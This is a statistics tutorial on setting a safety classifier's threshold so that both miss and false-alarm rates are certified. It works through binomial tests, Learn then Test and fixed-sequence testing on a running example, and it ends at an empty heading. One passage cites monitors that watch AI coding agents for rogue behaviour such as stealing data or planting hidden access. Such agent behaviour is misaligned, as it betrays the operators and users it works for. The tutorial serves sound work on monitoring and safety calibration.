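# Setting a Safety Classifier's Threshold with Guarantees on Both Misses and False Alarms

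## The two error rates and the limits to set on them

A safety classifier is a model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for harmful content, such as a request for help with a weapon or a message from a user at risk of self-harm. Most safety classifiers give each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be unsafe. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. A flag may lead to a refusal, a block or a human review. The score need not be a probability. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, require only that a higher score mean a higher chance of belonging to the class in question, which is true of most classifiers in common use.

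Training fixes the score, but the threshold can still move afterwards, and its position determines how the errors divide between two kinds. An unsafe input that scores below the threshold slips through, which is a miss. A safe input that scores at or above it draws a flag, which is a false alarm. The two remaining outcomes, a flagged unsafe input and a safe input that passes, are correct. Each error has a rate, and each rate is a probability within one class of inputs:

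miss rate: M(t) = P(score < t | the input is unsafe)

false-alarm rate: F(t) = P(score ≥ t | the input is safe)

Engineers call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, and they call 1 − M(t) the recall or sensitivity. Statisticians call the errors type I and type II, but these labels can mislead. Tong and colleagues use "type I" for whichever error the user most wants to limit, so in their cancer diagnosis example it means a missed cancer.

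Raising the threshold can only increase M and lower F. A toy example from the same paper shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.36 then misses 5% of unsafe inputs and flags 36% of safe ones. At a threshold of 1, both rates are 16%. At 2.05, the false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but the classifier misses 52% of unsafe inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all such pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the recall on the vertical. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but only a better score can shift the curve itself. Limits of 5% on misses and 2% on false alarms, for example, define a small rectangle in the top left corner of the plot, and a threshold can meet both limits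 only if the curve enters that rectangle. For bell curves of this width, the two centres would have to be at least 3.7 standard deviations apart.

A limit on the overall share of errors barely constrains misses when unsafe inputs are rare, because that share is a sum of the two error rates weighted by the proportions of safe and unsafe inputs. If one input in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a milder case, in which posts on a Chinese microblog were sorted into reports of real strikes and noise. Censors had removed many of the real reports, and standard methods that minimise overall error misclassified between 67% and 100% of those that remained. Methods with a 20% limit on that one error kept it between 15% and 20%. The two class-conditional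 rates also stay the same when the mix of safe and unsafe inputs changes, provided that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Xia, Zhao and colleagues prove this for the best attainable classifier, and it holds for any fixed threshold. Attackers who change their methods can break the condition, because they alter the distribution of unsafe inputs.

### True rates and counted rates

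M(t) and F(t) are defined over all the inputs the classifier will receive, so an operator can't observe them directly. The operator can instead estimate them from a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The share of unsafe examples missed at threshold t estimates M(t), and the share of safe examples flagged estimates F(t). The error in each estimate depends on how many examples of the relevant class the set contains.

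The running example from here on uses a calibration set of 300 unsafe and 3,000 safe examples. The operator will accept a true miss rate of at most α₁ = 0.05 and a true false-alarm rate of at most α₂ = 0.02. Unsafe examples make up a much larger share of this set than of real traffic, where finding 300 might require labelling 300,000 inputs. Because each rate is calculated from only one class, this difference doesn't matter as long as the examples within each class resemble those that will arrive in use. The miss rate is estimated less precisely than the false-alarm rate. When the true rates equal their limits, the standard error of the counted miss rate is about 1.3 percentage points, a quarter of its limit, while that of the counted false-alarm rate is about 0.26 points, an eighth of its limit.

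Choosing the highest threshold with a counted miss rate of at most 5% does not guarantee that the true miss rate is within that limit. In the running example, this method gives a threshold that misses 15 of the 300 unsafe examples. Tong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with the two bell curves described above. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, with the two classes equally likely, and for each set chose the least cautious threshold that kept the counted rate of the prioritised error at or below 5%. They knew the curves, so they could compute the true rate for each threshold, and only about half of the thresholds kept it under 5%. The result applies to both misses and false alarms because the two curves are mirror images.

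Cross-validation, the usual remedy for over-fitted estimates, did no better. It split the examples of the prioritised class into five equal parts and averaged their error rates, and again about half of the thresholds broke the limit. It didn't help because no model is being trained here, and the average of the error rates on five equal parts is the same as the rate on the whole.

The one-half comes from a binomial calculation. Let t\* be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly 5%. The chosen threshold is above t\*, and therefore breaks the limit, whenever 15 or fewer of the 300 unsafe calibration examples score below t\*. Each example does so with probability 0.05, so the number that do is binomial with a mean of 15, and the chance of 15 or fewer is about 57%. In roughly one draw in ten, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold is 7% or more. The same calculation for false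 alarms, with 60 flags allowed among 3,000 safe examples, gives a 53% chance of breaking the 2% limit. More data makes the typical excess smaller but barely changes how often it occurs. With a hundred times as many examples, the spread would be ten times smaller, but the chosen threshold would still break the limit in about half of all draws, because the rule lets the error rate on the calibration examples go right up to the limit.

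The risk of missing the target is greater when the same data are also used to fit the score. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, studied classifiers that fit the weights of several biomarkers and the threshold together, aiming at 95% sensitivity. Sensitivity was 95% by construction on the fitting data but fell below 95% on average on new data. Huang attributes the shortfall to over-optimism, because the fitting procedure favours weights that happened to look good on that sample. Choosing among many settings after training carries the same risk. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, compared a plain grid search with a statistically corrected choice over repeated splits of a real data set, with a 20% limit on the error. The grid search, which took the setting with the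 lowest measured error, exceeded the limit far more often than the tolerated one time in ten. Keeping the calibration set out of training deals with Huang's problem, but comparing many candidates on one calibration set requires a separate correction.

### A guarantee over the draw of the calibration set

No procedure that looks at a finite sample can promise that the true rate is under the limit, since any sample may be unlucky. It can promise that bad luck of this kind is rare. Write t̂ for the threshold that the procedure picks from the calibration set. For misses, the guarantee is

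P( M(t̂) ≤ α₁ ) ≥ 1 − δ

and for both limits together it is

P( M(t̂) ≤ α₁ and F(t̂) ≤ α₂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The operator sets the failure probability δ in advance, along with the limits. In the running example, δ = 0.1. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), the framework most of the later methods build on, defines risk control in the single-limit form. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) states the joint form.

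The probability in these formulas is over the random draw of the calibration set. Once the set is drawn and the threshold chosen, the true miss rate is fixed, either within the limit or outside it. With δ = 0.1, if many teams each drew their own calibration set and followed the same procedure, at most one in ten on average would choose a threshold that breaks a limit. So δ limits the share of calibration runs that fail in this way, while α₁ limits the share of unsafe inputs that are missed. Farzaneh and Simeone note that the selected setting need not be the best available and that its performance need not be uniform across conditions. For example, a classifier that misses 5% of all unsafe inputs could still miss 40% of a rare kind of attack.

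*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee that is easy to confuse with this one. Its method keeps the average error at or below α, where the average is over calibration sets as well as new inputs. Applied to misses, the method adds one imaginary miss to the count and divides by n + 1. With 300 unsafe examples and a 5% limit, it allows 14 misses, because 15/301 is just under 5%. The true miss rate then averages 4.98% over all possible calibration sets, but by the binomial argument above, about 46% of those sets yield a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds 5%.

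One of the paper's own experiments shows the spread. A model that marks polyps in images of the gut was calibrated on 1,000 images, with a 10% limit on the missed share of each polyp, and tested on the remaining 781. Over 1,000 random splits the mean was 9.87%, as the theory requires, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many single splits exceeded 10%. Some of that variation is noise from the 781 test images, but much of it would remain with unlimited test data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a comparable figure for the parent method, conformal prediction, which outputs sets of plausible labels. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 90%, the true share of sets that contain the right label typically falls between 88% and 92%. The average guarantee fixes the centre of this distribution, but the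 lower tail determines how often an operator draws an unfavourable calibration set, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out.

The right guarantee depends on how many times the operator will calibrate. A company that recalibrates hundreds of filters every week and cares about their combined error can accept the average guarantee, which allows a less cautious threshold. Someone who calibrates one safety classifier and leaves it in service for months relies on a single draw of calibration data, and a good average across other draws doesn't help if that one is unlucky. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) also observes that control with high probability over the calibration data may be the more relevant aim in practice. Conformal risk control is also technically difficult to apply here, because it relies on an error that never rises as the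 setting becomes more cautious, and its extension to several errors takes the most cautious of the separate settings. Moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, so neither end of the scale is cautious for both.

### From a workload to a false-alarm limit

The choice of α₂ is often arbitrary. Whether a limit of 2% is strict depends on the volume of traffic and on the base rate, the share of inputs that are unsafe. For example, a service might receive 100,000 inputs a day, of which 0.1% are unsafe, and use a classifier that runs exactly at the limits of the running example.

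| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe inputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 flags a day, 95 are correct, which is a precision of 4.5%. A reviewer reads 21 harmless inputs for every harmful one.

It is better to run the calculation the other way. Let N be the number of inputs a day, π the base rate and W the number of flags that the operator can handle in a day. Unsafe inputs produce at most πN flags, which leaves W − πN for false alarms, so the false-alarm limit should be

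α₂ = (W − πN) / ((1 − π)N).

With staff for 500 reviews a day, the limit is 400/99,900, or 0.40%, a fifth of the 2% limit in the running example. The 2% limit suits an operator who can review about 2,100 flags a day. Since W is a ceiling and the formula uses an expected number, it is prudent to set the limit somewhat below the formula's value. At 2%, the daily count of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 44.

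Some operators prefer to start from a target precision. For at least half of all flags to be correct, false alarms can't outnumber true flags, so the false-alarm rate must be at most 95/99,900, or about 0.095%. This limit depends heavily on the base rate, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If only 0.05% of inputs are unsafe, the number of false alarms barely changes but the number of true flags halves, which lowers precision. The limit based on workload is far less sensitive to errors in the base rate.

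Very low base rates are common in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise safety concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* reports that, by the company's figures, 0.05% of messages contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, which is nine million of the roughly 18 billion messages sent each week. At that volume, a classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 360 million harmless messages a week. Where a flag means a refusal, false alarms burden users instead of reviewers. Anthropic's production classifiers have a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, far below the 2% in the running example.

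Published precision figures deserve the same arithmetic. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors that watch AI coding agents for rogue behaviour such as stealing data or planting hidden access. Their best monitor, a language model that judges each step, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test set, the precision is

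0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60.

A monitor built from 847 fixed text patterns caught 86% of rogue runs, but it also raised false alarms on 78% of clean ones, and its precision was 9%. The 60% precision is a fair result, but only for that base rate. At the 0.1% base rate in the example above, the monitor with 60% precision would have a precision of 1.7% if its two error rates stayed the same.

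The 60% precision is uncertain for two reasons. First, the error rates come from only 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, so the 5.6% false alarm rate is based on six false alarms. A conventional 95% interval for that rate runs from 2.6% to 11.6%, which alone would put the precision anywhere between 42% and 77%. Second, the 108 clean runs were counterparts of the rogue ones, with the same tasks, whereas more than nine-tenths of the non-rogue runs in the larger set were ordinary work generated independently. The calculation assumes that the monitor raises false alarms equally often on both kinds. A limit that the calibration data can certify replaces the first uncertainty with a stated δ, but reducing the second requires collecting representative examples.

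### Certifying both rates or only one

With the limits chosen, an operator can pursue either of two aims. One is to certify both rates, as in the joint formula above. The other is to certify one rate and make the other as low as possible:

minimise F(t) subject to M(t) ≤ α₁.

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson aim, after the theory of hypothesis tests that fixes one error and minimises the other. Huang traces its use in classification to work by Greenhouse and Mantel in 1950, and notes that it suits medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to weigh against each other. For a single score, F falls as the threshold rises, so the best choice is the highest threshold that can still be certified for misses. Certification uses only the unsafe examples, and with enough of them the method always returns a threshold.

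This approach sets no limit on the second error rate. In the toy case with two bell curves, holding misses to 5% means flagging at least 36% of safe inputs, or about 36,000 a day in the service described above. Rava and Gang show the same problem on COMPAS, a data set on whether criminal defendants reoffend. Over 1,000 random partitions of the data, a Neyman–Pearson classifier with a 25% limit on one error rate kept that rate mostly below 25%, but the other rate was well above 25%.

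Certifying both rates protects against this, but the certification can fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in *Learn then Test* that some limits cannot be met on some data, in which case their procedure returns nothing. An operator may find that unwelcome, but a threshold that meets the miss limit and produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle is no more usable, and the operator learns before deployment that the two limits conflict.

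The Neyman–Pearson aim suits cases where fewer false alarms are better but no particular number is unacceptable. A safety classifier in service usually needs limits on both errors, because there is a number of misses that the operator cannot defend and a number of false alarms that reviewers cannot read or users will not tolerate. The running example therefore uses the joint aim. A single threshold must have a true miss rate of at most 5% and a true false-alarm rate of at most 2%, with a total probability of at most 0.1 that either limit fails.

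## Testing one threshold against both limits

Suppose the operator has fixed one threshold t before looking at the calibration set, perhaps because an earlier version of the classifier ran at that value. A hypothesis test can decide whether the calibration counts are good enough to certify it. The test starts from a pessimistic assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under it. With two limits, the null hypothesis is

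H(t): M(t) > α₁ or F(t) > α₂.

H(t) is the hypothesis that, at threshold t, the miss rate or the false alarm rate exceeds its limit. It is false only when both rates are within their limits, so rejecting it certifies both. If the hypothesis used "and" instead of "or", it would be easier to reject, but rejection would show only that at least one rate is within its limit, which is true even of a classifier that flags every input, since it misses nothing.

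In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues define this joint null for any number of limits and test it by testing each limit separately. Westphal and Zapf (2021) use the same construction in medical statistics in *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons*, where the null is that a diagnostic test falls short on sensitivity or specificity. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) traces it to Berger's 1982 work.

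### Exact tests for the two counts

Each of the n = 300 unsafe calibration examples scores below t with probability M(t), so the number of misses K is binomial. The p-value for the miss limit is

p₁ = P( Bin(n, α₁) ≤ K ),

the chance that a classifier exactly at its limit would miss K or fewer.

Whenever the limit is broken, a valid p-value must be at most u with probability at most u. To check that p₁ is valid, let k be the largest count whose p-value is at most u, so that p₁ ≤ u exactly when K ≤ k. A classifier with a miss rate above α₁ is less likely to produce k or fewer misses than one with a miss rate of exactly α₁. Its chance of doing so is therefore at most P(Bin(n, α₁) ≤ k), which is at most u by the choice of k. This holds without approximation, however good or bad the score is.

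With a 5% limit on misses, 8 misses among 300 unsafe examples give a p-value of 0.034, 9 give 0.065 and 10 give 0.112. At δ = 0.1, the test therefore allows 9 misses, or 3% of the unsafe examples. For false alarms, the same formula with n = 3,000 and a 2% limit gives a p-value of 0.083 for 49 flags and 0.106 for 50, so the test allows 49, or 1.63% of the safe examples. The allowed miss rate is 40% below its limit, while the allowed false-alarm rate is only 18% below its limit, because the set contains ten times as many safe examples as unsafe ones.

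Approximations are riskier with counts this small. Westphal and Zapf start from the usual normal-theory statistic, which divides the gap between the counted rate and the limit by an estimated standard error. They warn that it often certifies too easily when samples are small or rates are near 0 or 1. In the running example, a test using this statistic would allow ten misses. With only 60 unsafe examples, it would allow one miss, while the exact test allows none. A classifier exactly at the 5% limit would have a 19% chance of missing one or none.

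General-purpose margins, by contrast, can be too large. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a calibration on safe examples alone that adds a margin of √(log(2/δ)/2m) to the nominal false-alarm rate, where m is the number of examples. This margin holds for all thresholds at once, but for 3,000 examples and δ = 0.1 it is 2.2 percentage points. That exceeds the entire 2% limit, so the classifier could not be certified however well it performed on them.

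### Losses between 0 and 1

The exact test requires every example to be either an error or not. Some losses are graded. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for instance, scores an answer by the fraction of its retained claims that are false. An operator who screens whole conversations might similarly measure the share of harmful messages missed in each one. The sum of such fractions is not binomial, and *Learn then Test* supplies the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value instead:

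p = min{ exp(−n h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉ ) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

R̂ is the average loss on the n calibration examples, ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total loss rounded up, and e is about 2.718. The function h measures how far R̂ is below the limit. Both terms are upper bounds on the probability of getting an average this low when the true average is at the limit, so taking the smaller one requires no correction.

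Because the Hoeffding–Bentkus test covers any bounded loss, it is stricter than necessary when the errors are binary. For nine misses among 300, its two terms are 0.231 and 0.177, so the threshold fails. The test allows only eight misses, and 46 false alarms instead of 49. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore switch to the exact binomial p-value, which is the second term without the factor e, when the loss is binary. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) also uses binomial p-values for a safety monitor in which a cheap probe passes some inputs to a stronger model. The exact test is the right choice for ordinary misses and false alarms, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus test is right for bounded losses that take fractional values. Neither applies to unbounded losses, for which *Learn then Test* offers only a p-value that becomes valid as the sample grows.

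### Why the failure probability need not be divided

Let p₂ be the p-value for the false-alarm limit. The p-value for the joint null is the larger of the two:

p = max(p₁, p₂).

Certifying t when p ≤ δ means that both tests must pass, each at the full level δ. The proof shows that the two error probabilities do not add. If each test can go wrong one time in ten, the chance of wrongly certifying t is still at most one in ten, rather than two in ten.

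Suppose H(t) is true. Then at least one limit is broken; say it is the miss limit. If p ≤ u, then p₁ ≤ u as well, because p₁ is never larger than p. Hence

P(p ≤ u) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ u) ≤ u,

where the last step holds because p₁ is a valid p-value and the miss limit is broken. If the false-alarm limit is the broken one, the same argument works with p₂. If both are broken, either version will do. So p is valid for the joint null, whatever the true rates.

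The proof doesn't assume the two tests are independent, and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) gives it for any number of limits. The risks don't add together because a wrong certificate requires the classifier to pass a test for a limit it breaks, and having to pass the other test as well can't make that more likely.

Dividing δ is necessary if an operator wants to publish an upper confidence bound for each rate and claim that both bounds are correct with probability 0.9, because either bound can then fail by itself, whether or not the classifier meets its limits. Westphal and Zapf's joint confidence region requires the halved level, but their test of the two endpoints does not. Testing each limit at 0.05 in the running example would reduce the allowances to 8 misses and 47 false alarms, with no benefit to an operator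 who only needs the certificate. These results apply to a single threshold fixed in advance; searching over several requires further protection.

### The cost of having to pass both tests

The test is very conservative when both rates are near their limits. Misses come from the unsafe examples and false alarms from the safe ones, so the two results are independent, and the chance of passing on both is the product of the chances of passing on each. The table gives the chance of certification in the running example for several pairs of true rates.

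| True miss rate | True false-alarm rate | Chance of passing the miss test | Chance of passing the false-alarm test | Chance of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 6.5% | over 99.9% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 1.5% | 24% | 75% | 18% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 59% | 75% | 44% |
| 2% | 1% | 92% | over 99.9% | 92% |

A classifier at both limits passes on about one in 200 calibration sets, although δ allows one in ten. The fourth row is a bigger problem for the operator. Its true rates of 3% and 1.5% are well within the limits, yet the threshold fails more often than it passes. It is more likely to fail the miss test than the false-alarm test, so adding unsafe examples helps most. With 600 unsafe examples, the test would allow 22 misses and the chance of certification would rise from 44% to about 65%.

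The same problem arises in mediation analysis, which asks whether a cause acts through an intermediate variable. Both links in the chain must be real, so the null is again that at least one condition fails. *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows that when both component nulls hold and the p-values are independent and uniform, the larger one falls below t with probability t². At t = 0.1 that is 1%. The table's 0.5% is lower still because counts are whole numbers and neither test uses its full 10%. *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect* (2023) attributes the test's conservatism to the larger p-value not being uniformly distributed when both nulls hold.

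An operator can't validly recover the lost power by raising the cutoff to √δ, or 0.316. *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (2021) explains that this would be valid only if one knew that both component nulls were true whenever the joint null was, which an operator doesn't know. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.316 would allow 12 misses, and a classifier with few false alarms and a miss rate right at 5% would then pass 26% of the time.

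A smaller level cannot be guaranteed for the maximum p-value either. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that, under suitable conditions, the worst-case error of an intersection-union test equals its nominal level. The worst case arises when one condition is on its boundary and the others are almost certain to pass, as in the second row of the table. Less conservative tests exist for related problems, including one in *Optimal tests of the composite null hypothesis arising in mediation analysis* (2021), but that result does not carry over directly because its null is that at least one of two effects is exactly zero, while H(t) contains every pair of rates outside the permitted rectangle.

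Complete procedures are similarly cautious in simulations. Rava and Gang set both error limits at 10%, allowed a 5% probability of breaking either one, and repeated the calibration 5,000 times at each of several distances between two bell curves. Their method broke a limit in at most 0.50% of repetitions, and a version of Learn then Test did so in at most 0.66%. Both procedures search over pairs of thresholds and let the classifier leave some inputs undecided, so the joint test accounts for only part of the gap between these rates and 5%. Rava and Gang also point out that a rule passes only if there is evidence that its error rates are below the limits, which favours rules with some margin.

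### Two ways to test a rate within one class

Each test so far uses only the examples of the relevant class. This is valid even if the operator doesn't know in advance how many unsafe examples the calibration set will contain, because, given the labels, the number of misses is still binomial, with n equal to the number of unsafe examples in the set. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a method for screening DNA-synthesis orders, also calibrates its miss rate on hazardous sequences alone, but it uses conformal risk control, which gives a weaker guarantee that holds only on average.

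Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues take another route and rewrite a rate within one class as an ordinary average over all examples. For misses, the loss is 1 for an unsafe example that passes, 0 for an unsafe example that draws a flag, and α₁ for every safe example. If π now stands for the unsafe share of the calibration population, the average loss is

π M(t) + (1 − π) α₁,

and subtracting (1 − π)α₁ and dividing by π shows that this is at most α₁ exactly when M(t) ≤ α₁. The equivalence is exact for any π above zero. Because the loss takes the value 0.05 as well as 0 and 1, the binomial test no longer applies, and Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values throughout.

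With the rewriting, no result on the running example's 3,300 examples could certify the miss limit. Nine misses at a loss of 1 each and 3,000 safe examples at 0.05 each give an average loss of 159/3,300, or 4.82%, and a p-value of 0.89. Even with no misses, the average loss would be 4.55% and the p-value 0.33. The exact test within the unsafe class, by contrast, allows nine misses.

The loss of power comes from dilution. Safe examples add a constant that contains no information about misses, which shrinks the gap between a 3% miss rate and its 5% limit from 2 percentage points to 0.18. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound still allows for those constant terms to vary anywhere between 0 and 1. The sample needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size, so the total must grow by a factor of about 1/π² and the number of unsafe examples by about 1/π, which is roughly eleven here.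 Dilution is slight for false alarms because ten-elevenths of the set is safe. The rewriting allows 45 flags, compared with 46 for the same bound within the class and 49 for the exact test.

The rewriting makes more sense in the setting Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues designed it for, which was speeding up language models while limiting the loss of accuracy in the worst class. One of their experiments used a three-class task with 10,000 calibration examples. When three classes are similar in size, the factor 1/π is only about three, and every constraint becomes an average over the same data set, so one formula can handle them all. Using one formula has little benefit for a safety classifier with rare unsafe examples, so each limit should be tested within its own class.

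### Limits on precision

Some operators would prefer to certify precision, the share of flags that are correct, because it describes what reviewers will see. If the classifier flags m calibration inputs at a fixed threshold, the number of wrong flags is binomial with parameters m and 1 − precision. The p-value for a precision target of 80% is therefore P(Bin(m, 0.2) ≤ observed number of wrong flags). Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same approach for a classifier that may abstain, counting errors only among the predictions it makes.

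However, the calibration set must have the same mix of safe and unsafe inputs as real traffic, and the running example's set does not. At a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the classifier would flag 285 unsafe inputs and 60 safe ones in that set, a precision of 83%. At the same rates, its precision in the service described earlier would be 4.5%.

Precision also doesn't always rise with the threshold. A higher threshold removes both correct and wrong flags, and *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the numerator and denominator of its similar loss need not shrink at the same rate. Suppose 80 of 100 flags are correct, and a higher threshold removes 45 correct flags and 5 wrong ones. Precision drops from 80% to 70%. This can happen if some harmless inputs, such as security training material that quotes real attacks, score very high. So if one threshold fails, an operator can't be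 sure that a higher one will do better.

Very high thresholds are also a problem because they leave few inputs to test. If all m flags are correct, the p-value for an 80% target is 0.8 to the power m, which is below 0.1 only when m is at least 11. In their experiment with an abstaining classifier, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded settings that left fewer than 25 predictions.

MAPIE's *Precision control for a binary classifier*, a worked example from a Python library for risk control, shows both the need for a test and this limitation. It calibrates a small neural network on 500 synthetic points, with a precision target of 80% and a confidence of 90%. The threshold with calibration precision just above the target had 80.1% precision on the calibration set but only 76.3% on the test set. The certified threshold that MAPIE selected had 87.5% on the calibration set and 85.5% on the test set.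 The highest thresholds failed certification because they flagged too few points. Where they flagged none, precision was undefined and the code set it to zero. These figures come from one random split, so they don't measure how often the method succeeds.

Certifying the two class-conditional rates gives a precision guarantee indirectly. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, certify a monitor that warns when a robot is about to fail, with limits on both false alarms and failures not caught in time. If the detection rate is at least β, the false-alarm rate at most α and the base rate π, then

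precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

The bound needs no extra test and uses up none of the failure probability. It rises with the base rate π, so a reliable lower estimate of π is enough. Across the targets that Podolinsky and colleagues tried, the bound was between 58% and 71%. It held in every certified run on tasks like those in the calibration set, and in 70% to 100% of runs on new tasks, where the theory no longer guaranteed it. They had only 14 runs in all, and some of those produced no certificate.

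For rare harms, the indirect test is hard to pass. In that service, a precision of one half required a false-alarm rate of at most 0.095%, and a test on 3,000 safe examples can certify that limit only if it finds no false alarms. Testing precision directly can require fewer labels. The operator runs the fixed threshold on live traffic, labels the first 100 flagged inputs and certifies a precision of at least one half if no more than 43 are false alarms. Producing 100 flags at these rates takes about 53,000 inputs, but people need to label only the 100. The result holds only if the base rate stays the same, and it places no limit on misses, since a classifier that flags only the most blatant attacks can have perfect precision.

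## Searching many thresholds in a fixed order

Most operators would rather test a grid of thresholds, such as every multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1, and deploy the best one that passes. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The real figure is lower because thresholds tested on the same calibration set share examples, so their results tend to move together. But a test designed for one threshold doesn't guarantee that the chance of any bad threshold passing stays below δ.

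### One guarantee for every certified threshold

*Learn then Test* tests the joint null hypothesis H(t) for each candidate threshold t, using the larger of the p-values for misses and false alarms. A multiple-testing procedure takes the p-values for all the candidates and returns a set of certified thresholds, which may be empty. The procedure must control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability that the set contains at least one threshold that breaks a limit. In the notation of *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016), this is P(V > 0), where V is the number of true null hypotheses that the procedure rejects.

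The central theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues says that if the family-wise error rate is at most δ, then

P( M(t) ≤ α₁ and F(t) ≤ α₂ for every certified t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the operator may deploy any threshold in the set. The proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ the set contains no bad threshold, and in that case no way of choosing from it can produce one. The choice can even depend on the same calibration data. An operator can compare the counted false-alarm rates of the certified thresholds and take the lowest, and the guarantee still holds. The counted rate at the chosen threshold may be flattering, because the operator picked it for being low, but the certificate covers only the limits. Podolinsky and colleagues use this freedom in their robot monitor. Among the thresholds that pass, they deploy the one that catches the most failures in time.

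A looser standard would not justify choosing freely among the certified thresholds. The false discovery rate, for example, is the expected share of wrong certificates among all those issued. A procedure that holds it at 10% could certify 50 thresholds, of which the highest five miss too many unsafe inputs. An operator who picks the highest certified threshold to keep false alarms down would then deploy one of those five.

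### Fixed-sequence testing and its proof

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by testing each of N thresholds at level δ/N, which becomes very strict on a fine grid. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division:

1. Before looking at the calibration counts, put the candidates in an order t₁, t₂, …, t_N.
2. Test H(t₁) at the full level δ.
3. If the test passes, certify t₁ and test the next candidate, again at level δ.
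4. Stop at the first failure, and certify nothing from that point on, however small the later p-values are.

Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) use this method in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*. Their system recommends every item that scores above a cutoff, and they choose the cutoff to limit the share of poor items. They start at 0.99, where lists are short and safe, and lower the cutoff by 0.01 at a time until a test fails, then use the previous cutoff. The search can test 99 cutoffs, each at the full δ.

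To see why this is valid, suppose that some thresholds in the order break a limit, since otherwise no certificate can be wrong. Let t_k be the first of them. The true rates and the order determine k, and neither depends on the calibration set, so k is a fixed number even though nobody knows it. The procedure cannot skip a candidate. To certify any bad threshold it must therefore reach t_k and pass it, which gives

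family-wise error rate = P(the procedure reaches t_k, and p_k ≤ δ) ≤ P(p_k ≤ δ) ≤ δ.

The last step holds because p_k is a valid p-value and H(t_k) is true. Only the test at t_k can produce the first error, so later bad thresholds can add errors only to runs that already contain one. The argument needs no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other, which matters because they all come from the same examples. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the same proof for a sequence of hypotheses about how long a treatment's effects carry over.

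Angelopoulos and colleagues go further and state that the family-wise error rate equals P(p_k ≤ δ). This requires that passing at t_k implies having passed at every earlier candidate, a condition they leave out. The condition holds when the p-values rise steadily along the order, as they do for the miss limit alone, but not in general.

The drawback of testing each threshold at the full level is that one early failure ends the search. The US drug regulator, the FDA, warns of this in its guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints. If the first endpoint in the sequence has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001, researchers cannot claim an effect on the second. Ignoring the first result would give them extra chances of a false positive. The FDA therefore calls the choice of order critical, and notes that the best order is often impossible to know in advance.

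### The miss limit alone and the umbrella algorithm

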